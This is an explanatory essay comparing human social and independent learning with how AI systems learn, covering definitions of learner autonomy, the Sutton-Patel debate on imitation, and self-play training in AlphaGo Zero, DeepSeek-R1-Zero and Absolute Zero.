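Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at the theory of natural selection. Both had read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply, and both had spent years collecting specimens abroad. Without a shared background like this, their reaching the same theory would be a strange coincidence. This background helped, but it wasn't enough on its own. Plenty of other naturalists had also read Malthus, and Thomas Huxley said he felt stupid for not having thought of the idea himself.

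One way to test how far discoveries are inevitable is to estimate how many would be repeated if they were not. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. The share of apples that exactly k people reach for is about e⁻¹/k!. The table compares the resulting numbers with the 264 repeated discoveries that Merton and Elinor Barber studied.

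| Number of people | Discoveries in Merton's count | Apples out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | cannot be counted | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four or more | 34 | 19 |

The match is close for two and three people, though Merton found more discoveries with four or more. In the apple model, nobody reaches for 37% of the apples, and 58% of the rest have only one taker. Scientists could therefore repeat each other's discoveries often and still miss a third of those within their reach. The match does not show that they do miss a third, because Merton's list was not a random sample and historians disagree about what counts as the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz, for example, built calculus on different concepts. But a long list of repetitions cannot by itself establish that a discovery would have happened whoever was alive.

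Collins's laser builders fit this picture. A British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with an advanced version of the laser, so that version would have appeared soon without the Canadians. But the simpler version, which they built first, does not seem to have occurred to either rival. They built it by trial and error, despite written and spoken assurances that it could not work, so they had to ignore a mistake in the shared stock of knowledge.

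### Do people also learn how to learn?

So far, this section has covered what people learn, such as facts or how to build a laser. Heyes argues that people also get some of their ways of learning from others. In her *Grist and mills*, the grist is knowledge and the mills are the mental processes that take it in. Heyes thinks culture supplies the grist and also builds several of the mills, which many researchers assume come from genes. In her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the mills built by culture include imitation and mindreading, which is working out what other people think, want and feel.

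Reading is her clearest case. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading, yet learning to read changes the brain considerably. In one imaging study, written sentences produced stronger activity across large areas of the brain in literate adults than in illiterate ones. Literate people also process speech differently, with spoken words activating visual areas of their brains. One small area responds to written words so reliably, and in such a consistent place, that a researcher who did not know the history of writing could easily think it was innate. A specialised brain area is therefore poor evidence that a skill is genetic.

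Heyes gives further evidence that learning from others uses the same mechanisms as learning alone. Species that are good at learning alone tend to be good at learning from others, and even solitary animals such as the common octopus and the red-footed tortoise can learn socially. Learners can still differ in how much attention they pay to other people, and experience affects this. In an experiment by Behrens and colleagues, people chose between two options using displayed numbers and a stranger's advice, each of which was reliable at some times and misleading at others. They gave more weight to whichever had been right recently, and brain activity suggested that they tracked the reliability of both in the same way. People can therefore learn from experience whom to trust, but only if they later find out whether the advice was good, which Ben may never do.

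Imitation is harder to explain, because a learner has to match what an action looks like to what it feels like to perform. This is especially difficult for facial expressions, since she cannot see her own face. Heyes thinks children learn these matches by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors and having adults copy their expressions. In *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System* (2007), Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes tested whether experience can change the matches. Watching someone move an index finger normally makes the muscle that moves one's own index finger slightly more responsive. This effect reversed after adults practised moving their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and their index finger when they saw a little finger move.

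The experiment shows that experience can alter these connections in adults, but not that it creates them in infants. Michael Tomasello and Esther Herrmann hold that children are born ready to learn their culture's skills through imitation and instruction. Evolutionary psychologists of the Santa Barbara school go further and propose innate modules for learning from others. Heyes grants that this view is simple and plausible, since natural selection would have favoured anything that made such learning easier. Imitation by newborns would be strong evidence for it, but researchers disagree about whether newborns imitate.

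A human upbringing alone does not produce a human learner. In the 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never spoke. This result is consistent with the view of Heyes, who accepts that genes give humans a more sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful general learning and memory. The dispute is about whether genes also prepare people specifically for imitation and mindreading.

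The evidence on mindreading conflicts. The Nicaraguan signers understood false beliefs better after learning more words for mental states, which supports Heyes. But Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (2005) that infants looked longer when a person searched for a toy in its new location without having seen it move, as if they expected her to be mistaken. Infants of that age have had few conversations about beliefs, so this result counts against Heyes. However, when Louisa Kulke and colleagues (2018) tried to repeat four influential experiments that used a related method, which tracks where people look in anticipation, they could reliably reproduce only one. Reading shows that culture can create a new way of learning, but whether culture also created imitation and mindreading remains open.

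### Matching quantities without number words

Researchers can also test whether people get methods of thinking from their culture by studying people whose culture lacks a particular method. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) found in *Number as a cognitive technology* that they don't even have a word for "one". When the researchers started with ten spools of thread and took them away one at a time, speakers used the same word for a single spool as they did for up to six.

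The researchers then asked people to match spools with an equal number of uninflated balloons. Science News' *Numbers beyond words* reports that they almost always matched a visible line of up to ten spools correctly. They often made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity, for instance after watching an experimenter drop spools into a can one by one. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can understand without number words that two sets are exactly equal, but need the words to keep track of a quantity once it is out of sight.

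In a companion study, *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) found that Americans performed much like the Pirahã when prevented from counting. Years of using number words had not improved their ability to judge quantities without counting. Number words seem to help only while a person is using them.

Caleb Everett and Keren Madora challenged part of this result in *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012). They found that Pirahã speakers in another village made mistakes even when the objects were in view. They suggested that the villagers Frank and colleagues tested had done better because Madora had previously introduced invented number words there. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that number language helps people recognise exact quantities above three. Researchers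 disagree about whether people without number words can match larger quantities they can see, but either way, these people have difficulty remembering such quantities exactly.

### Does school make people better at reasoning?

If schools teach ways of thinking as well as facts, an extra year of school should raise scores on intelligence tests. Comparing people who stayed in school with those who left would not show this, because people who do well on such tests tend to stay longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies that dealt with this problem and together covered over 600,000 people.

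*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) sets out how much a year of schooling raised IQ scores in three kinds of study. The gain was 5.23 points, on a scale where most people score between 85 and 115, in studies comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are almost the same age but differ by a year of schooling. It was 2.06 points in studies comparing people before and after a government raised the school-leaving age, and 1.20 points in studies that followed people through higher education and adjusted for their childhood scores.

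Eriksson and colleagues think the last figure is too high. A single childhood test measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only some of the advantage that university students started with, and the rest looks like an effect of university. Using data on British people born in 1970, they corrected for this and for the coarse scoring of the adult test, and the estimate fell to 0.4 points per year.

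The evidence for earlier schooling is much stronger. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports a study of over 100,000 men, which found that they gained 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling also improved working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

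It is less clear what the higher scores mean. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach particular knowledge and skills, and that pupils may do better on reasoning tests partly because they pick up useful strategies and get used to taking tests. The paper that describes the Norwegian reform also found, in its own data, that education improved specific skills rather than general ability. For example, a pupil who has learned to rule out wrong answers one at a time will do better on a pattern puzzle, even if nobody has taught her that puzzle. An experimenter who watched her solve it would probably think she had worked it out alone.

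## How have AI researchers defined independent learning?

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued in *Intelligent machinery* (1948) that it would be unfair to expect a machine fresh from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has spent twenty years in contact with other people. He thought that an isolated man develops no intellectual power. A person has to absorb other people's techniques for about the first twenty years of his life, and may then make a very few discoveries to pass on. Turing therefore regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole.

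The remark about isolation is probably too strong. Deaf children with no language to copy have invented a basic grammar, though their families gestured to them. But a long apprenticeship followed by a small contribution is a fair description of the inventors Jones studied.

Turing also discussed the objection that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its maker's. He compared this to giving a teacher the credit for his pupils' discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that his methods had worked, but would not claim the results unless he had communicated them. By this standard, a learner can be taught a great deal by other people and still deserve credit for a result, as long as nobody gave the learner that result.

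Turing (1950) returned to the subject in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he answered an objection from Ada Lovelace. She had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could only do what people knew how to order it to do. One version of her objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain that his own "original work" did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. His reply shows that if depending on teaching disqualifies a machine from originality, it disqualifies people too, though it does not show that machines can originate anything.

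Turing wanted to build something like a child's mind and educate it, rather than program an adult mind. He traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, which correspond roughly to priors, social learning and individual learning. He had tried teaching a simple machine by reward and punishment, but thought this could be only part of teaching. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

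Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that learning the sounds of 40,000 English words takes about 400,000 bits. If each reward or punishment conveys one bit, a child would need about 60 a day until the age of 18 just to learn what the words sound like. Turing's solution to this limit on rewards and punishments was to also teach the machine to take instructions in a language.

Turing treated teaching as part of what makes a mind intelligent. Many later researchers have wanted machines to rely less on what people already know, for quite different reasons. Five of their definitions follow. Some define autonomy and others intelligence, but each gives a sense in which learning can be the learner's own.

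### The designer's knowledge

The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They use "agent" for anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. According to the version in Arundel Notes' *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts (what it perceives) and learning.

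Russell and Norvig argue that an agent should learn because its designer's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and an agent that cannot learn will keep acting on that knowledge anyway. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will do this dozens of times without learning that the check is pointless. Her evolved plan usually works, but she cannot change it when it fails. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear does better than one that follows a fixed route because it can adjust its plan.

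Russell and Norvig think it sensible to give an agent some built-in knowledge, because without that or any experience it could only act at random. Evolution similarly gives animals reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn. With enough experience, the agent's behaviour can become practically independent of what it started with. Course notes from UMBC, an American university, are stricter. They state that a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and conclude that a system guided by its designer's prior decisions is not autonomous. That conclusion treats autonomy as all or nothing rather than a matter of degree, and hardly any learner could qualify, because someone or something has to decide how a learner learns.

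Under this definition, only the designer's knowledge counts against an agent. If a lost robot asks a passer-by for directions, it hears the answer through its microphone, so the answer is a percept like any other. The definition is harder to apply to a language model. Its designers chose the text it learned from, but other people wrote nearly all of it. Russell and Norvig wrote the definition long before large language models existed, and it does not specify when an agent's life begins. If the model's life begins with pretraining, the text is something like a long series of percepts. If it begins when the company releases the model, everything the model has learned by then is prior knowledge.

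### Experience instead of human examples

David Silver, who led the development of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton object more directly to human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability "by learning predominantly from experience". They use "experience" to mean "data that is generated by the agent interacting with its environment" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a lecture by Sutton, describes this as learning "autonomously".

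Silver and Sutton argue that human data will run out, and that even an unlimited supply would not contain what people have yet to discover. They imagine training an agent to imitate human reasoning at different times in history. An agent trained 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. To get from one way of thinking to the next, people had to form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their hypotheses when the results contradicted them.

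The example shows that physics would not have advanced through imitation alone. Experience alone may not have been enough either, because everyone who changed physics had studied the physics they were changing. Silver and Sutton do not claim that it would have been, since "predominantly" leaves room for some human data. One of their examples, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more, so people supplied about 0.1% of the total. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the system depended on the human proofs, just as hours were a poor measure of how much the baker owed to her first lesson.

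Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the results of an agent's actions, rather than from a person's opinion of the actions beforehand. Suppose a system suggests a cake recipe. If an expert rates the recipe just by reading it, the system can only learn to write recipes that look good to experts. It learns something about which recipes make good cakes when somebody bakes the cake, eats it and says whether it was good. People are still involved, but as part of the agent's environment.

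The definition therefore allows some social learning. An agent that asks a question and hears the answer has generated data by interacting with its environment. The same could be true of an agent that chooses a book and reads it. The definition excludes human examples that somebody prepared in advance for the agent to copy, and that would stay the same whatever the agent did.

### Learning a lot from a little

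In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet judges a learner by how efficiently it acquires skill. He argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a particular task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A program's superb chess may therefore reflect what its developers supplied more than its own ability to learn.

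For a learner that reaches a set level of skill, his formula comes down to:

efficiency = the average, over many tasks, of difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are how much of the information needed for the task the learner had at the start. Experience is how much relevant information the learner received while learning. Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the simplest solution that would have worked in training. The full formula also weights some tasks more than others and averages over the possible courses of training.

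Suppose two people are learning to bake a kind of bread with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience worth 0.2 to become good at it, so she scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 0.5, and scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. These numbers are made up, because difficulty, priors and experience are all fractions of the information in a perfect solution, which nobody knows how to measure for bread.

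The first baker gets the same score whether her experience came from her grandmother or from her own failed loaves, because the formula includes the amount of information but not its source. If her grandmother's instructions had covered everything, the bread would have required nothing beyond her training. The difficulty would have been zero, and so would her score, however good the loaf. Chollet's definition therefore excludes skill that a learner was simply given, but someone who takes a short lesson and works out the rest scores very well.

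Chollet counts the developer's knowledge as part of what a system starts with. He wants systems to handle situations that neither they nor their developers have encountered before, so that a developer can't anticipate the test and prepare the system for it.

The main problem with Chollet's formula is that it measures information by the length of the shortest program that would do the job, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find this length. He offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, and designed one himself, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule. The puzzles are meant to need only knowledge that people have very early in life, such as that objects persist and can be counted. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive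 games.

Restricting the puzzles in this way only partly equalizes people's priors, because schooling can improve performance on reasoning tests. An adult who solves an ARC puzzle in a minute has probably been solving puzzles since nursery school.

### Control over one's own learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), the cognitive scientist Dupoux and the AI researchers LeCun and Malik focus less on what a system learns from than on who runs the learning. They describe a toddler with a new toy, who may try things at random, watch another child, follow her father's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and who moves between these as she likes. An AI model's learning is "outsourced" to engineers, who collect and select the data, decide which kind of training comes first, and check whether it worked. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that current systems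 lack three abilities found across the animal kingdom: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing.

Their proposed remedy has three parts, which they call Systems A, B and M.

| | System A | System B | System M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | learns by observing | learns by acting | decides what to learn from, and how |
| In children | telling speech sounds apart | learning to walk | looking at faces, asking for help when unsure |
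| In AI | learning to predict text or video | reinforcement learning | mostly the work of engineers |
| Main weakness | cannot choose its data, and confuses correlation with cause | needs a great many attempts and a clearly specified reward | nobody has built a complete one |

Systems A and B can make up for each other's weaknesses. By observing, System A builds a model that predicts what will happen next, which lets System B plan instead of trying everything blindly. Failed predictions can also serve as rewards, so that the learner explores what it does not yet understand. System B finds better data for System A. Even newborns do this when they turn towards faces or speech.

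Imitation requires learning both by watching and by trying. A girl who wants to throw a ball like her brother has to watch him, work out which of her own movements would match what she saw, try them, and watch again. Heyes thinks children solve this matching problem by learning. Dupoux and colleagues note that robotics researchers usually avoid it by having a person steer the robot's limbs, which records the right motor commands directly. But a person then has to steer the robot through each new skill, which limits how many it can learn.

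System M monitors simple signals, such as surprise, uncertainty, tiredness or another person's gaze, rather than processing sights or movements itself, and it connects or disconnects the other systems accordingly. During sleep, for example, the brain blocks movement and most sensory input while memory and learning continue. A language model's developers instead fix the order of its learning, with a long phase of observation in pretraining followed by a separate phase of reinforcement learning. Dupoux and colleagues remark that scientists, engineers and students already perform the role of System M in AI research.

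Dupoux and colleagues think System M should be fixed at birth, as if evolution had designed it. They suggest finding a design by simulating the whole life of an agent that learns under a given System M, scoring the result, and adjusting the starting design for the next agent. People would still choose the environments and the measure of success. Because each lifetime gives only one data point for improving the design, the method would need millions of simulated lifetimes. They offer only a blueprint, and estimate that fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away.

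In an appendix, they list learning from other people, which they call "accelerated, distributed learning", among the advanced abilities that a good System M makes possible. This learning ranges from noticing what others pay attention to, through copying and guided learning, to taking in rules and abstract knowledge through language. To do it well, a learner has to notice when someone is trying to communicate, for instance by pointing or making eye contact, and judge whom to trust.

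Dupoux and colleagues therefore criticize language models for nearly the opposite reason that Silver and Sutton do. They argue that current systems cannot learn socially, because engineers choose the sources and decide which ones are reliable. A chatbot can compare two web pages during a conversation and prefer the better one, but this doesn't change its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned in training.

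The definition excludes learning that somebody else directs, which includes a good deal of human learning. A school decides what its pupils will study, in what order and by what method, and tests whether they have learned it. Pupils keep some control, since they can daydream or ask a question. Control over learning may also come partly from other people, if Heyes is right that culture builds some of the mechanisms people learn with as well as supplying what they learn. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that people acquire learning strategies by going to school, but argue that a fixed System M could still produce these strategies, a claim that no experiment has yet tested.

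### Finding out what is true

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik distinguishes finding out about the world from passing on what people have said about it. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik point out that someone can transmit a belief faithfully whether or not it is true. To find out whether it is true, a learner needs some contact with the world, such as through perception or experiment.

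They illustrated the difference with a task: drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base that can be traced. In problems like this one, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time, and adults did so more often. Most of the language models tested did worse, but they are now several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems. The distinction does not depend on these scores, because a model could pick the teapot after reading about someone who had traced one.

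*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, which Henry Farrell, Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans published in Science in 2025, extends the argument. They argue that these models belong with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of the models as agents with minds of their own. A market price for wheat, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about the supply, and it would be odd to ask whether the price had learned about wheat independently.

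Gopnik and her co-authors do not regard transmission as a failing. Libraries only pass on what people have written, and are useful for that reason. By this definition, a system that only transmits is not an independent learner, however much it contains. Most people did not learn most of what they believe independently either, just as Hardwig's Ben did not when he took Ann's word about the drug.

The definition is also harder to apply to language models trained by reinforcement learning. A model rewarded only when its program runs or its proof is valid gets a signal about whether it was right that doesn't depend on what people have written about the subject. This signal is available only for problems that somebody has set up a way to check, but on those problems the model is doing more than passing on what it read.

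### The seal hunt

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put some of the human evidence to Sutton in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Sutton said that language models only mimic people, while people understand the world. Patel suggested that children begin by imitating too. Sutton disagreed completely, saying that he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. He said that psychologists recognise basic processes for prediction and for trial and error, but not for imitation. He dismissed school as an exception, since squirrels learn about the world without it.

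Patel then described the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, saying that hunting seals in the Arctic takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so young people have to imitate their elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton agreed, but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He allowed that it may distinguish people from many animals.

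Sutton and Patel were partly talking about different things. Sutton was talking about how learning works, and Heyes gives him some support, since she thinks learning from others uses the same mechanisms as learning alone. Patel was talking about where the information comes from. A young hunter may use the same mental processes as a squirrel and still depend on his elders to learn that seals keep breathing holes open under the snow.

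Sutton overstated his case about psychology. Researchers have studied imitation for more than a century. They dispute whether newborns imitate but agree that older children do.

"Small" is also hard to interpret. An Inuit hunter probably spent far more of his life learning to see, walk and throw than being shown how to hunt, so Sutton is right if "small" refers to time. But Franklin's sailors could also see, walk and throw. Whatever else went wrong for them, they had not been shown how to hunt as the Inuit did, which is the part of learning that Sutton calls small.

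Earlier in the interview, Sutton had argued that a language model is not a good starting point for learning from experience. He said that prior knowledge has to be a first guess that later events can confirm or correct, and that a model that predicts text has no goal by which to tell a right action from a wrong one. Patel replied that developers already give such models the goal of solving difficult mathematics problems. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but said that a system has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

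### Is imitation a kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel expanded on his side of the interview in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous with each other. In Patel's view, pretraining is reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts for one token (the unit of text a language model predicts, often a word or part of one), and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that token.

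A short calculation supports part of this. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability p. Pretraining adjusts the model in whatever direction raises log p most quickly, which one can write as ∇ log p. Now suppose that the model has to guess a token instead, and earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A correct guess leads to the same adjustment, ∇ log p, but happens only a fraction p of the time, so the average adjustment is:

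p × ∇ log p

Both methods push the model in the same direction. But if p is 1 in 10,000, the guessing model needs 10,000 attempts on average to get each reward, while pretraining shows it the right token straight away. This is Turing's point about rewards, and Patel makes a similar one about longer tasks, where a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn roughly one bit from whether the final answer was right. He concludes that developers could not have trained models to solve olympiad problems by reinforcement learning from scratch. The models needed human text first, so that some of their early attempts would succeed.

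The calculation leaves out Sutton's point in the interview that a model's predictions during pretraining do not affect what text comes next. By contrast, a hunter who treads too heavily on the ice will scare the seal away from its hole. He has to learn how his actions affect what happens later, and predicting a fixed text does not teach that.

Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, an analogy he borrows from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Coal will run out, but people needed it to get from water wheels to solar panels. He also cites the Go program AlphaGo, which started from human games and surpassed every human player. Its successor AlphaZero became even better without starting from human games.

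He also thinks human culture is closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning from scratch, since nobody invents the language they speak or most of the technology in their phone. He acknowledges that people who learn from their culture are not predicting the next token, but they are not trying to maximise a well-defined reward either. He agrees with Sutton on much, including that current models learn very inefficiently and do not keep learning from their users.

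### Sutton's position in 2026

Sutton gave more weight to learning from other people the following year, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed. He called learning from others "extremely important" and said that society, culture and language give people big advantages. He still denied that any of this is supervised learning, in which a learner sees the correct output for each input. A pupil who is told that the capital of France is Paris hears the right answer but still has to find out how to move her mouth to say it. Javed added that copying Sutton's mouth movements exactly would produce a different sound, because their bodies differ.

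Sutton's argument is a good one about muscles, but he applies it too broadly. The pupil worked out how to pronounce the capital's name, but the hard part of learning a capital is knowing which city it is. She could not have discovered that by moving her mouth, and learned it from the teacher.

Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He had told Patel something similar in 2025, that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be a mistake but has always been one in practice, because researchers become attached to it. So his view of prior knowledge seems to have changed mainly in emphasis. He expects future robots to begin with copies of what earlier robots have learned, since it would be wasteful for each to start again.

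Javed went further towards Patel's position. He wants systems to learn from human culture as part of their experience and does not object to any amount of pretraining. The big disagreement, he said, is that "we don't let them learn after that". He described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. If independence means being able to revise what one has learned in this way, it matters much less who first supplied the knowledge.

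## What happens when machines learn without human examples, or from one another?

The first version of AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves before it practised against itself. DeepMind, the AI company that developed it, later built AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes this later program.

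### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started with a neural network set to random values, so its first moves were random too. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 possible continuations. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would by itself. The program plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its error, which is roughly:

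error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's estimate of it. If the network rated a position as even (v = 0) and the player won, the first part is 1. If it had estimated 0.8, the first part would be 0.04. The second part compares p, the network's probability for each move, with π, the probability the search assigns that move after looking ahead, and is smallest when the two agree. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

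After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100–0.

The score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues therefore trained an identical network to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network, but was losing to it within a day. Because the imitating network never practised, AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-written knowledge of Go. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Human games may give a program a head start, but in Go one did not need them to reach a superhuman level.

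AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later used previously unknown variations more often. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games that AlphaGo Zero played. It is therefore easier to compare AlphaGo Zero with a whole tradition of Go players than with one player. Its discovery of the corner sequences shows that they are latent solutions for a learner that can practise this much, but not that any one person could have found them all.

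Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go built into the program. It had the complete rules, including which moves were legal and what position each would lead to. Its scoring system gives a definite result even if play stops early, which the usual human scoring rules do not always do. The network's input had the same 19 × 19 layout as the board, and the training process used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value. The list leaves out general methods that people had also developed, such as the search and a network design borrowed from image recognition.

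Knowing the exact rules was a big advantage because the program could calculate the consequences of a move without making it. An Inuit hunter could not rehearse 1,600 hunts before taking a step and be sure that real seals would behave the same way.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers often train language models on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped this stage. They suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model tries.

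Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The training process then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. The method works only on questions the model already answers correctly some of the time.

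During training, the model wrote about 5.3 million practice answers, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1 had seen many human examples before its reinforcement learning began. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones. People had also written many of the practice questions, including about 26,000 mathematics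 problems with answers, mostly from exams and competitions.

Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model might have picked up its reasoning from another AI system. To check this, Guo and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before the first AI systems trained to reason at length. After this training, it scored 22.3% on the same examination, compared with 7.9% for a version trained in the usual way to follow instructions. Copying from earlier reasoning systems therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, though copying from people still could, because Qwen2-Math-7B had also learned from human mathematics.

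The starting model made a large difference. Guo and colleagues first tried two smaller models, which repeated themselves as their answers got longer and barely improved on the examination. One was about the same size as Qwen2-Math-7B, which did improve, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen2-Math-7B's specialised mathematical pretraining may have helped.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human practice questions as well. Their model sets its own coding problems, each involving a program, an input and an output. It then has to work out one of these from the other two. For example, given a program that reverses a list and the output 3, 2, 1, it might have to find an input that produces that output. The researchers' software runs the program in Python to check the answer.

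The model also earns a reward for setting useful problems. This reward is zero if the model always or never solves the problem, and 1 minus the success rate otherwise. A problem the model solves one time in eight earns 0.875, while one it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. The formula therefore favours the hardest problems the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

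The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input, and say that even this was unnecessary. Although the model practised only on code, one version's average mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Across coding and mathematics, it scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

The size of the gain again depended on the starting model. In a family of models specialised in code, the combined score rose by about 6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 10 points for one with 7 billion and 13 points for one with 14 billion. A general model with 8 billion parameters, from the Llama family, gained only 3 points, and it gained slightly more when trained on human problems instead.

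The table sets out what people left out of each system's training and what they still supplied.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | human games | worked solutions after pretraining | worked solutions and human problems after pretraining |
| Starting point | random network | model pretrained mostly on human text | models pretrained mostly on human text |
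| Source of practice | its own games | largely exams, competitions and other human problems | its own problems, of three types that people chose |
| Check on success | rules of Go | reference answers and software tests | running the code |
| Other human contributions | search method, network design, board symmetries | reward rules, instruction to reason before answering | reward rules, programming language, instructions for setting problems |

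AlphaGo Zero fits Silver and Sutton's idea of learning mainly from experience. The two language models fit it only if we leave out their pretraining.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

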